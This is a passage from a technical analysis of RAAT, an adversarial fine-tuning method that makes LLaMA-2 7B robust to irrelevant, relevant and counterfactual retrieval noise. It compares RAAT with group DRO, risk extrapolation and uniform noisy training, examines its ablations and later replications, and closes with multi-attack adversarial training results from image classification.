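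Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four context versions and gets ten wrong in each version, but a different ten each time. Its error rate is 10% both on average and on the worst version. If an adversary picks the worst version for each question, the error rate is 40%, because 40 questions have a version that the model gets wrong. Group DRO would not distinguish this model from one that fails on the same ten questions in every version. RAAT's objective does, which is a reason to prefer it for a system that should answer a given question the same way whatever else the search returns.

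On small image datasets, Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained against such an adversary ("max" models) usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher on each type than models trained against that type alone. They also proved, for a simple artificial task, that for some pairs of alterations no model does better than chance on average against both. The three types of retrieval noise probably conflict less, since answering from the golden passage is the right behaviour with all of them.

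Because the inequality holds for every version, RAAT's objective is an upper limit on the average loss of each noise type and of every mixture of types. If training brought the objective down to 0.2, no type could have an average loss above 0.2 on the training questions. The limit is loose while the objective is high. In the two-question example it is 1.1, so the average loss with irrelevant noise could rise from 0.25 to 1.0 without exceeding it. A limit on training loss also doesn't automatically apply to new questions.

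The guarantee covers only one type of noise per prompt, because no context version holds more than one added passage. A real search can return both a relevant passage that lacks the answer and a false passage. Tramèr and Boneh tested a similar case, in which an adversary blends two alterations of the same image. Attacks that blended two kinds of pixel noise were no stronger than attacks that chose between them, but blending pixel noise with rotation made the attack stronger. A model that withstands each type of retrieval noise separately may therefore fail when they occur together.

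RAAT's adversary can also be too strong. To match it, a retriever would have to return, for each question, the kind of passage that this model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues prefer a few predefined groups for a similar reason. They argue that a very broad set of possible test distributions can make a model overly pessimistic, because training then prepares it for implausible cases.

Group DRO goes too far in the other direction for retrieval, since its mixtures treat the noise type as unrelated to the question, when the two are probably related. A question about a famous bridge will bring up many passages about that bridge, and hence relevant noise, whereas an obscure question may bring up passages about something else. Real retrieval noise falls somewhere between one mixture for all questions and the worst type for each, and where it falls would depend on the retriever and the collection.

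Konti and colleagues combine the two maximums by putting a worst case for each example inside a worst case over groups. Their method first alters each training example to raise its loss, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and then raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses on the altered examples. RAAT's data would fit this design if the groups were its three question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ, with 1,500 training questions each. The inner step would choose the context version with the highest loss for each question, and the outer step would give more weight to the set with the highest average of those losses.

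### Negative weights and risk extrapolation

The spread penalty takes RAAT outside group DRO. Unless the software detaches the lowest loss, the weights for question 1 are 1.18 on relevant noise and −0.18 on the golden passage alone. These add up to 1, as a mixture's weights do, but a mixture can't give any group a negative weight.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use negative weights on purpose. They train on data from several domains, such as photographs from different places, and want the model to work in a new domain that may differ from these more than they differ from each other. If the average loss is 0.4 in one domain and 0.6 in another, group DRO considers only mixtures of the two, whose losses lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Risk extrapolation also allows weights of −1 on the first and 2 on the second, which give 0.8, the loss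 one would expect if the shift from the first domain to the second went twice as far.

Their minimax version sets a lowest permitted weight, λ_min, and finds the worst combination of the m domain losses under that limit:

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_{e}\mathcal{R}_e \;+\; \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e}\mathcal{R}_e$$

ℛ_e is the average loss in domain e. This is group DRO when λ_min is zero. If λ_min is negative, every domain except the worst gets that negative weight, and the worst gets correspondingly more weight. Another version, which Krueger and colleagues found simpler, more stable and more effective, adds the variance of the domain losses to their sum.

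RAAT's update on question 1 can be read in the same way, as training for noise about 18% further from the golden passage than the relevant passage is. However, risk extrapolation works with averages over whole domains, while RAAT works with the four losses of one question. With λ_min at −0.18 and four domains, risk extrapolation would give the worst domain a weight of 1.54 and the other three −0.18 each, whereas RAAT gives the two middle versions zero weight. RAAT's negative weight also varies from question to question, while λ_min is fixed.

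An experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows that raising the loss on an easy domain can be worthwhile. The task was to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and the digits were red or green. A green digit had an 80% chance of being high in one training domain and a 90% chance in the other. In the test domain the chance was 10%, so a model that had learned to use colour would usually be wrong. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

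| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| Risk extrapolation, variance version | 71.5 | 68.7 |

Group DRO barely helped, because colour predicted the label well in both training domains and therefore in every mixture of them. Risk extrapolation lost about 16 points of training accuracy but gained over 50 points of test accuracy. The experiment was designed to be extreme, and Krueger and colleagues mark some of the results as tuned on the test set. When they ran the variance version on four standard datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, without access to the test domain, its accuracy was within one point of ordinary training on each.

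RAAT could benefit in the same way only if a bad habit gave the model a low loss on the golden passage alone. One possible habit is answering the viaduct question by naming the only river in the text, without checking whether the passage says that the viaduct crosses it. This works when the prompt contains only the golden passage but fails when a second passage names the River Lenn. A negative weight on the golden version would discourage the habit a little, but training on counterfactual noise discourages it directly, so the negative weight probably adds little.

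Krueger and colleagues also warn that their method cannot distinguish a domain the model hasn't yet learned from one that is inherently noisy, so it can make predictions equally bad in every domain. It performed poorly in their tests when noise differed between domains. Counterfactual noise comes close to this situation when the model can't identify which of the two answers is false. The loss on that version then can't fall very far, and a strong penalty on the spread would raise the golden loss toward it. The effect in RAAT should be small because the penalty weight is only 0.1.

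### Which group DRO findings carry over

RAAT's four groups, one for each version of the context, differ only in how hard they are. They are equal in size, whereas much of the literature on group DRO concerns rare groups. They also share the same questions and answers, so the type of noise doesn't help predict the answer, unlike negation words in MultiNLI, which help predict contradiction.

Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant to be tuned. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on land or water backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%. The adjustment is unnecessary here because the four versions form groups of equal size, so the added term is the same for all of them and never changes which one has the highest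 loss.

Rebalancing the data helps less here too, because uniform noisy training is already balanced. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that the usual benchmarks for worst-group accuracy are heavily imbalanced. Balancing groups and classes by dropping or reweighting examples matched the best specialized methods, while being faster and adding no settings to tune. Some of group DRO's advantage over ordinary training on those benchmarks may therefore come from correcting the imbalance, a gain it can't repeat on RAAT's balanced data.

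Balanced sampling isn't always enough, however. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, sampling all groups equally gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group, against 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. They point out that equal sampling doesn't produce equally low losses when some groups are harder to fit than others. The same applies to noise types, and this is the remaining argument for giving more weight to the types with higher losses.

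Idrissi and colleagues also concluded that knowing the groups matters most for choosing among trained models, and much less during training. For retrieval noise, this suggests a simpler alternative to RAAT. One could train on all four context versions equally, save several checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on its worst noise type, measured on held-out questions.

Group distributionally robust optimization seems to work fairly well even with imperfect groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated an experiment on hair colour in celebrity photographs, replacing the attribute that mattered, gender, with a related one (wearing lipstick) and adding four irrelevant ones. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Wrong labels should matter even less for worst-case selection, which never uses the name of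 a noise type. If text matching mislabels a useful passage as relevant noise, the version of the example with that passage will tend to have a low loss, and RAAT will seldom select it.

The finding about training length is the most likely to carry over. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on MultiNLI for either 20 epochs or 3. The table shows test accuracy.

| Length of training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
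|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| 3 epochs | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

After 20 epochs, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, and group DRO made almost no difference to test accuracy. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4. The celebrity photographs showed the same pattern. Waterbirds was a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even after full training, though it reached 86.0% with early stopping.

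The reason is that a model with no training loss is already optimal under both objectives. The same holds for RAAT, and it is possible to put a limit on how far the objectives can differ. Losses are never negative, so the highest of four is at most their sum, which is four times their mean. The values therefore always come in this order:

$$\text{plain average} \;\le\; \text{group DRO} \;\le\; \text{RAAT} \;\le\; 4 \times \text{plain average}$$

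For the two questions these are 0.475, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9. Once uniform noisy training has reduced the plain average to 0.01, RAAT's value is at most 0.04, so worst-case selection can improve little on the training questions. Any advantage has to arise earlier, while the losses are still substantial.

RAAT's two epochs are closer to the short MultiNLI runs than to the long ones, but an epoch can involve different amounts of training in different methods. Over its two epochs, RAAT's generation loss trains the model on each question's answer twice, apart from the small negative weight on the easiest version. If uniform noisy training also runs for two epochs, it trains on each answer eight times, once per version per epoch, so it may memorize the answers sooner. A difference in their test scores could then come partly from the amount of training on each answer and partly from the choice of noise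 type.

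## What the experiments show

Fang and colleagues tested RAAT on RAG-Bench, a benchmark they built for the purpose. LLaMA-2 7B's exact match (EM) score, averaged over the four context versions, was 82.23 after RAAT and 79.73 after uniform noisy training. This 2.5-point gap is the main evidence that worst-case selection works better than training on every version.

### RAG-Bench as a test

RAG-Bench has 4,500 training questions and 3,000 test questions, both drawn equally from its three question sets, plus 300 validation questions. Because every prompt includes the golden passage, the benchmark doesn't measure what a model does when the search fails.

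The noise in the test questions follows the same recipe as the noise in the training questions, so uniform noisy training and RAAT train on the kinds of passages that the test contains. Fang and colleagues compared them with three other ways of fine-tuning the same model, which train less on these kinds of passages. One uses only golden passages, one uses the top two retrieved passages, and RetRobust uses a random mix of high-ranked, low-ranked and unrelated passages. None of the three trains on falsified passages.

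The scores with counterfactual noise are surprisingly high, given that the model has to choose between two competing answers. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie et al., 2025) estimated which test questions LLaMA-2 7B can answer from memory. Among questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer, the share was about 9% in Natural Questions, 34% in TriviaQA and 19% in WebQ, an unweighted average of about 20%. If the RAAT-trained model relied on memory for that 20% and guessed between the two passages for the rest, its EM would fall from 83.07 with the golden passage alone to about 50, but it fell only to 82.10.

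The model is probably using some cue to tell the true passage from the false one. The cue could be position. Fang and colleagues' notation lists the golden passage first, and if their prompts kept that order in both training and testing, the model could learn to trust the first passage. The cue could also be an inconsistency left by the editing, which changes the answer but not the rest of the passage. A passage might say the viaduct crosses the River Lenn and still mention "the Oswin valley" two sentences later. Neither cue would help much against a false web page written from scratch. Any such cue was also available in uniform noisy training, so it doesn't obviously favour RAAT, but it makes the counterfactual scores a poor guide to how the model would handle real misinformation.

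### The main comparison

The table gives EM for LLaMA-2 7B in each condition, with the average F1 in the last column.

| Training method | Golden alone | With irrelevant noise | With relevant noise | With counterfactual noise | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.80 | 42.87 | 39.73 | 38.37 | 43.19 | 56.68 |
| Golden passages only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 | 76.50 |
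| Top two retrieved passages | 73.40 | 74.80 | 69.10 | 65.67 | 70.74 | 77.55 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 | 77.41 |
| Uniform noisy training | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 | 84.27 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 | 86.35 |

RAAT's average EM is 39 points higher than that of the model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on golden passages alone accounts for 26.4 of those points, and a good part of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Under EM, "The viaduct crosses the River Oswin" is wrong if the reference answer is "River Oswin", and fine-tuning teaches the model to give the short form. Ding and colleagues saw an extreme case of this with the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, which scored 2.21 before fine-tuning and at least 35 after every kind of fine-tuning they tried.

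RetRobust scores only 1.3 points higher than training on golden passages. Uniform noisy training scores 8.85 points higher than RetRobust, and RAAT adds another 2.50. So most of the benefit of training on noise comes from including all the noise types in the training set, and less comes from choosing among them by loss.

Even the 8.85 points don't measure the effect of noise alone, because uniform noisy training also gives the model four times as many examples, all with the golden passage. It beat RetRobust by 6.4 points when the test prompt held only the golden passage, without noise. Part of its lead must therefore come from something more general than resistance to noise, such as extra practice at copying an answer out of a passage.

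RAAT's EM lead over uniform noisy training is 2.90 points with the golden passage alone, 1.53 with irrelevant noise, 2.67 with relevant noise and 2.87 with counterfactual noise. The largest gain is in the condition without noise, although a method that teaches resistance to noise would be expected to gain the most when there is noise. Averaged over the three noisy conditions, EM was 0.6 points lower than with the golden passage alone for uniform noisy training and 1.1 points lower for RAAT. F1 was 1.6 points lower for uniform noisy training and 1.1 points lower for RAAT. RAAT scored higher in all four conditions, but its scores didn't clearly drop less with noise.

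### Sampling error, repeated runs and training budgets

A score on 3,000 questions would change somewhat with a different 3,000. The standard error measures the typical size of that change. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.82 and n = 3,000, the standard error is 0.7 points of EM. If the two methods had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.0 point. It is probably smaller, because they answered the same questions and both tend to miss the hard ones. If exactly one method was right on 10% of the questions, it would be about 0.6 points.

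RAAT leads by 2.7 to 2.9 points in three of the conditions, which is about three to five standard errors. Its 1.5-point lead with irrelevant noise is less convincing, at 1.5 to 2.6 standard errors. Averaging over the four conditions reduces the error only a little, because they share the same questions and so don't provide 12,000 independent answers. Luck in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

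Training also involves chance, because a different random order of the questions would produce a slightly different model. Fang and colleagues report one score per method and no repeated runs, so the size of this variation is unknown. If scores from runs of the same method had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a gap of 2.5 would be less than two standard deviations. Three runs of each method would have largely resolved this uncertainty.

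The paper also gives training settings only for RAAT, not how long the baselines were trained. If uniform noisy training did train on each answer four times as often as RAAT, a shorter run or a lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap between them. The validation set is too small to choose these settings reliably, because with 300 questions the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two methods.

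### The noise classifier

RAAT's noise classifier is a linear layer added to the model, with one label for each of the four context versions. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of π, its loss on that version is −log π. The total loss for a question combines this classification loss with the adaptive loss from the earlier training step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

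An untrained classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.25 has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. In question 1 of the earlier example, the adaptive loss was 1.081, which doubles to 2.16. If the classification loss is the mean over the four versions, it would make up nearly 40% of the total loss at the start. Its share falls as the classifier learns, since a probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.11.

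The rationale for this term is that a model that can recognize noise will make better use of the passages around it. The reference answer is never a training target for the classifier, so the classifier can help only indirectly, by changing the internal representations the model uses to write its answer.

Fang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot those representations, taken from the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt. After RAAT, prompts with counterfactual noise formed a clearly separate group, while the other three versions lay close together. The researchers take this as indirect support for the method. It also suggests that the model learned one useful distinction, whether the prompt contains a conflicting answer, but didn't separate all four versions cleanly. Because t-SNE can distort distances between groups, the plot is weak evidence either way.

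Removing the classifier lowered scores only slightly, with average EM falling from 82.23 to 81.71 and average F1 from 86.35 to 85.86. EM fell by 0.30 points with the golden passage alone, 0.46 with irrelevant noise, 0.37 with relevant noise and 0.90 with counterfactual noise. Most of these differences are smaller than the standard error of a single score, though all are losses. Without the classifier, RAAT was still 2.0 points ahead of uniform noisy training, and it needed only the smaller amount of computation estimated earlier.

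The only other ablation removed the spread penalty, kept the classifier, and gave an average EM of 81.57. Fang and colleagues never removed both, so they did not test selection by the highest loss on its own. If the two effects add up, selection alone would score about 81.05, or 1.3 points above uniform noisy training. That is a guess from two single runs, and the two terms may well overlap or interact.

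Two other comparisons would help explain the gain. Uniform noisy training with the classifier added would show how much the classifier contributes without selection. The second comparison would train on one randomly chosen context version per question, with the same number of updates as RAAT. If random choice did as well, RAAT's advantage would come from its shorter or less repetitive training, not from selecting the noise with the highest loss.

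### RAAT as a baseline in later papers

Four later papers trained or tested RAAT as a baseline. They used ordinary search results instead of RAG-Bench's constructed prompts, so the golden passage was sometimes missing.

Sun and colleagues stay closest to the original setting, with LLaMA-2 7B, the same three question sets and the same retriever, DPR. They gave the model the top three passages for each of 3,000 questions. On about 34% of these questions, the passages lacked the answer and the model couldn't supply it from its training either. They score "I don't know" as the correct response to these questions. Their method, Divide-Then-Align, further trains a RAAT-trained model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to teach it when to abstain.

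| Percentage of questions | No fine-tuning | RAAT | RAAT, then Divide-Then-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and correct abstentions, all questions | 42.2 | 46.2 | 64.1 |
| Correct answers, where the model or the passages had the answer | 64.1 | 70.2 | 63.7 |
| Correct answers, where only the passages had it | 49.9 | 61.7 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers, where only the model had it | 85.8 | 76.3 | 68.9 |
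| Correct abstentions, where neither had it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

The model trained with RAAT never abstained. RAAT's training data always contain the answer, so the model has no chance to learn to abstain. A model that answers every question can't score above about 66% on this test, and RAAT reached 46.2%. Divide-Then-Align's 18-point lead comes entirely from abstaining. It correctly answered about 42% of all questions, fewer than RAAT alone, and correctly declined another 22%.

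RAAT raised the score from 49.9 to 61.7 when the passages contained the answer. When the answer was only in the model's memory, the score fell from 85.8 to 76.3, so RAAT seems to have made the model rely more on its passages even when they are useless. In the same study, RetRobust, which unlike RAAT includes training prompts without the answer, raised the corresponding score from 82.1 to 90.0, but on the larger LLaMA-2 13B.

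Sun and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, which removes most of the advantage of learning the short format. By that measure, RAAT scored only 4 points higher overall than the untuned model, compared with a gain of 39 points in EM on RAG-Bench. The two tests also differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the view that much of the gain on RAG-Bench came from learning the format and from a test that matched the training data.

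The other three papers all include Llama-3 8B, a newer model from 2024. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how answers change when the same five passages appear in a different order. *CL-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains on easy passages before hard ones. Ding and colleagues propose no method of their own, so their study is the closest to an independent replication. The table gives each paper's average score over its question sets. Ding and colleagues and *CL-RAG* use EM, while *Stable-RAG* uses a looser score that accepts any response containing the reference answer.

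| Study, with Llama-3 8B | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RetRobust | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 34.78 | 49.15 | 47.82 | 44.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | 45.89 | 55.66 | 55.90 | 41.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 45.66 | 42.13 | 47.08 | 47.50 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used the top retrieved passage in Ding's study and the top five in Wang's. Scores can't be compared between rows, but RAAT's rank within each row varies a good deal. RAAT scored slightly above RetRobust in one study, 3.5 points below it in another and 15 points below it in the third. On RAG-Bench, it had been 11 points ahead.

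The result from Wang and colleagues is the hardest to explain, because training with RAAT made the model worse. RAAT trains on prompts with at most two passages, and the test used five. That mismatch may have hurt the model, but a baseline trained on golden passages scored 50.94 on the same test. A problem in the reimplementation is at least as likely a cause.

Ding and colleagues also trained the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, which is close to RAAT's original model. They used five retrieved passages per test question and added HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. RAAT's average EM was 40.64, against 40.74 for RetRobust and 41.66 for ordinary fine-tuning on the top passage. RAAT had the best score of any method on Natural Questions (42.91) but scored well below RetRobust on TriviaQA (51.65 against 57.61).

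They conclude that adversarial losses such as RAAT's greatly help weaker models. For RAAT, they base this on a comparison with the untuned model, which scored 2.21. On average, RAAT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. They describe RAAT only as a penalty on the gap between the best and worst retrieval cases and don't specify the noisy passages it trained on, so their version may differ from the original.

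Zhang and colleagues found that RAAT scored about 0.4 points higher than RetRobust on Llama-3 8B and 0.5 higher on Qwen3-8B. ATM, another adversarial training method, beat RAAT by 1.3 points on each model, and Stable-RAG beat it by 4.8 points on Llama-3 8B and 2.3 on Qwen3-8B. Shuffling the retrieved passages lowered the RAAT-trained Llama-3 8B's score by 1.8 points on Natural Questions, 3.4 on TriviaQA and 3.8 on HotpotQA. Stable-RAG, which trains for stability under reordering, lost 1.4 points or less on each dataset.

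The four papers show that RAAT isn't reliably better than simpler methods when the test uses ordinary search results. They don't show whether training on the context version with the highest loss beats training on all four versions, because none of them compares RAAT with uniform noisy training, and the methods they do compare it with train on different data. The only direct evidence on that question is still the single experiment on RAG-Bench.

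### What the 2024 result can tell about current models

Newer models already handle retrieval noise better than LLaMA-2 7B, so robust training has less to improve. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), GPT-3.5 lost accuracy as the share of noisy documents rose and was least accurate at 80%. GPT-4o-mini, with the same baseline method, lost no accuracy.

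In Ding's study, RAAT trailed ordinary fine-tuning on the top passage by 1.0 point on LLaMA-2 7B and by 4.8 points on Llama-3 8B. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint may interfere with learning from clean passages once a model is already robust. In Zhang's study, RAAT scored 1.8 points above the untuned Llama-3 8B but 0.1 below the untuned Qwen3-8B, the newest model it was tested on in any of these papers.

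Noise is still a problem, however. Zeng and colleagues found that robustness to altered documents was the weakest point of the retrieval-augmented systems they tested, whatever the size or architecture of the generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steep drop on MuSiQue with misleading passages, described earlier, also suggests that capable models remain vulnerable when a question requires several facts. RAG-Bench is an easier test, with one or two passages per prompt that always include the answer. A current model would probably score so high on it that no training method could improve the result much.

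The 2.5-point gain is therefore reasonable evidence that RAAT as a whole beat one uniform noisy training run on LLaMA-2 7B, with the same kinds of noise in training and testing, but not an estimate of the gain for newer models. A useful test would repeat the comparison on a recent small open model, with several runs per method, and include questions whose passages lack the answer.

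## Does training on the costliest type neglect the others?

RAAT's 2.5-point lead is an average over four context versions, and a method that always trains on the highest-loss version could improve on the hard ones while getting worse on the easy ones. A noise type could be neglected in the sense that it gets few updates, because it seldom produces the highest loss, or in the sense that the trained model handles it worse than it would have after uniform noisy training. Either can happen without the other. Every context version contains the golden passage and has the same correct answer, so an update on relevant noise can also lower the loss with irrelevant noise, and the model can learn to handle a type well with hardly any updates on it.

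Uniform noisy training is the right comparison for the second meaning because it gives every version the same weight. Comparing with untuned LLaMA-2 7B would hide almost any neglect, because every kind of fine-tuning Fang and colleagues tried raised EM by more than 20 points in all four conditions.

### How selection can correct itself

If the loss with one type of noise keeps rising on the training questions, RAAT will eventually train on that type. In question 1 of the earlier example, relevant noise has the highest loss, at 1.0, and irrelevant noise has a loss of 0.2. Suppose that training on relevant noise made the model worse at ignoring unrelated text, so that the loss with relevant noise fell to 0.5 while the loss with irrelevant noise rose to 0.6. Irrelevant noise would then have the highest loss, and RAAT would train on it the next time question 1 came up.

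With two epochs, RAAT trains on question 1 only twice, so it has one chance to correct a problem specific to that question. A general decline is easier to catch. If the model gets worse at ignoring unrelated text, the loss with irrelevant noise will also rise on the next few hundred questions, and RAAT can correct the decline on any of them. Its 9,000 updates leave plenty of time to correct a general decline that starts early, but little time for one that starts near the end.

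The correction also starts late by design, because RAAT selects a type only once its loss exceeds all the others. While the loss with relevant noise stays at 1.0, the loss with irrelevant noise could rise from 0.2 to 0.9 without RAAT selecting that type. Uniform noisy training would keep lowering the same loss, perhaps to 0.05. An easy type can therefore end up with a higher loss than under uniform noisy training, even when selection works as intended.

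Another problem arises if the highest loss can't fall. Suppose the model can't tell whether the answer is "River Oswin" or "River Lenn". Both start with the same token, so the model can be sure of "River" but can do no better than give "Oswin" a probability of 0.5. The average loss per token is then (0 + 0.693) / 2, or about 0.35. If most questions were like this, counterfactual noise would still have the highest loss whenever the other losses were below 0.35, and training on it would teach the model little except the answers to those questions. The loss with irrelevant noise could drift up to 0.35, where the model gives the correct tokens a typical probability of 0.71. This didn't happen on RAG-Bench, where the RAAT-trained model scored almost as well with counterfactual noise as with the golden passage alone.

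### What RAAT selected, and what happened to irrelevant noise

Fang and colleagues recorded which type of noise RAAT selected at each of the 9,000 updates. It mostly selected relevant and counterfactual noise, the two types that had hurt the untuned models most. Irrelevant noise was therefore neglected in the sense that it was selected less often.

The difference in training could be large. Over two epochs, uniform noisy training would use each context version 9,000 times, while RAAT has 9,000 updates to divide among all four. If, hypothetically, a tenth of those went to irrelevant noise, it would get 900. RAAT picks the version with the highest loss whether or not training on it helps. Fang and colleagues interpret the counts as a sign that RAAT prioritizes the examples that do most for robustness, but only the test scores can show whether it does.

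The full method's scores show no neglect in the second sense, since RAAT beat uniform noisy training in every condition, including the two it seldom trained on. The result changes without the spread penalty. The table shows EM scores on RAG-Bench.

| Context version | Uniform noisy training | RAAT without the spread penalty | RAAT without the classifier | Full RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 80.17 | 83.03 | 82.77 | 83.07 |
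| With irrelevant noise | 81.20 | 79.86 | 82.27 | 82.73 |
| With relevant noise | 78.33 | 80.57 | 80.63 | 81.00 |
| With counterfactual noise | 79.23 | 82.80 | 81.20 | 82.10 |
| Lowest of the four | 78.33 | 79.86 | 80.63 | 81.00 |

Removing the penalty lowered EM with irrelevant noise by 2.87 points, to 1.34 points below uniform noisy training. F1 fell from 86.80 to 83.92, compared with 85.27 for uniform noisy training. This was the only condition in which any variant of RAAT scored below uniform noisy training. Irrelevant noise was the best of the four conditions under uniform noisy training but the worst under RAAT without the penalty.

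One would expect this if training on the costliest type favoured the hard types at the expense of an easy one. Still, the lowest of the four scores was 1.5 points higher than under uniform noisy training, so even this variant achieved the aim of a worst-case objective. The standard error of a difference is 0.6 to 1.0 points by the earlier estimate, so the 0.70-point rise with counterfactual noise is within sampling error. The 2.87-point fall is about three to five standard errors, but the 1.34-point shortfall against uniform noisy training is only about one to two. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

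The noise classifier doesn't seem to protect the model's score with irrelevant noise. The run without the penalty kept the classifier, which trains on all four versions of every question, but its score with irrelevant noise still dropped. The run without the classifier kept the penalty, and its score with irrelevant noise stayed above that of uniform noisy training.

A shortage of updates doesn't fully explain the fall either. RAAT should also seldom select the version with only the golden passage, because it is easy, yet the score on that version barely changed without the penalty (83.03 against 83.07). Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on golden passages alone, and it lost only 1.3 points when they added irrelevant noise at test time, while RAAT without the penalty lost 3.2. If too few updates were the only cause, RAAT shouldn't have lost more than that model, since it had at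 least some training on irrelevant noise.

Training mostly on the other two types may have taught the model a habit that fails on irrelevant noise. Counterfactual noise is an edited golden passage, so the two passages in those prompts resemble each other, and the model may have learned to find the answer partly by comparing them. That comparison wouldn't help when the noise is unrelated to the golden passage. This is a guess, and a bad training run would explain the result just as well.

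It is also unclear why selection didn't correct the problem. If irrelevant noise had come to have the highest loss during training, RAAT should have selected it more often. The published counts are for the full method, so they can't show whether this happened in the run without the penalty. Irrelevant noise may never have had the highest loss in training, because loss, unlike EM, grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Relevant noise could therefore cause fewer wrong answers than irrelevant noise and still have a higher average loss.

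### How the spread penalty might protect an easy type

The result fits Fang and colleagues' explanation that the penalty guards against overfitting to one type of noise. So does the gap between the best and worst EM across the four conditions, which was 2.1 points with the penalty, 3.2 without it and 2.9 for uniform noisy training.

How the penalty could do this needs explaining, because its gradient involves only the versions with the highest and lowest loss, and it gives the lowest-loss version a negative weight or none. The version with irrelevant noise usually has the lowest loss or one of the middle two, so the penalty trains the model on it directly only when it has the highest loss.

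One way it could help is by changing what the model learns from the costliest version. Suppose that the gradient with relevant noise is the sum of two parts: s, which teaches the model to take this answer from the golden passage, and n, which teaches it to disregard the added passage. The golden version has nothing to disregard, so its gradient is just s. With Δ as the gap between the highest and lowest losses, the update then follows

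$$(1 + 2w\Delta)(s + n) - 2w\Delta\, s \;=\; s + (1 + 2w\Delta)\,n$$

In question 1, s keeps a weight of 1 while n gets 1.18, so the penalty strengthens the part of the update that teaches the model to resist the added passage, but not the part that teaches it the answer. Ignoring an on-topic passage that lacks the answer is much the same skill as ignoring an off-topic one, so an update on relevant noise could also help the model resist irrelevant noise. Real gradients won't split this neatly into s and n. The explanation also fails if the software detaches the lowest loss, because s and n then both get 1.18.

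The penalty could also widen the mix of versions that RAAT trains on, because it lowers the highest loss faster. Comparing how often each version is selected in runs with and without the penalty would test this.

Both effects look small next to a change of 2.87 points, because a model that already answers about 80% of questions correctly probably has only a small gap between its highest and lowest losses on most of them. A minority of questions with wide gaps could still account for most of the penalty's effect. Until someone repeats the ablation, we can say only that the penalty may protect accuracy under irrelevant noise, and that variation between training runs could explain much of the difference.

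### Image classifiers trained against several attacks

Researchers had studied the same problem in image classifiers between 2019 and 2022, with much more evidence on each type. In their experiments, an attacker alters an image slightly to make the model misclassify it. Three common types of attack use different measures to limit the size of the change. An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel, but each by only a small amount. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a great deal. An ℓ2 attack falls between the two.

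Tramèr and Boneh compared their "max" strategy, the counterpart of worst-case selection, with their "avg" strategy, the counterpart of uniform noisy training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, repeated the comparison with their own models and attacks. Both studies used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly under attack. In the last column, the attacker can use whichever type of attack works on a given image.

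| Study and dataset | Strategy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | Avg | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | Max | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR10 | Avg | 64.1 | not used | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR10 | Max | 65.7 | not used | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | Avg | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
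| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | Max | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR10 | Avg | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR10 | Max | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |

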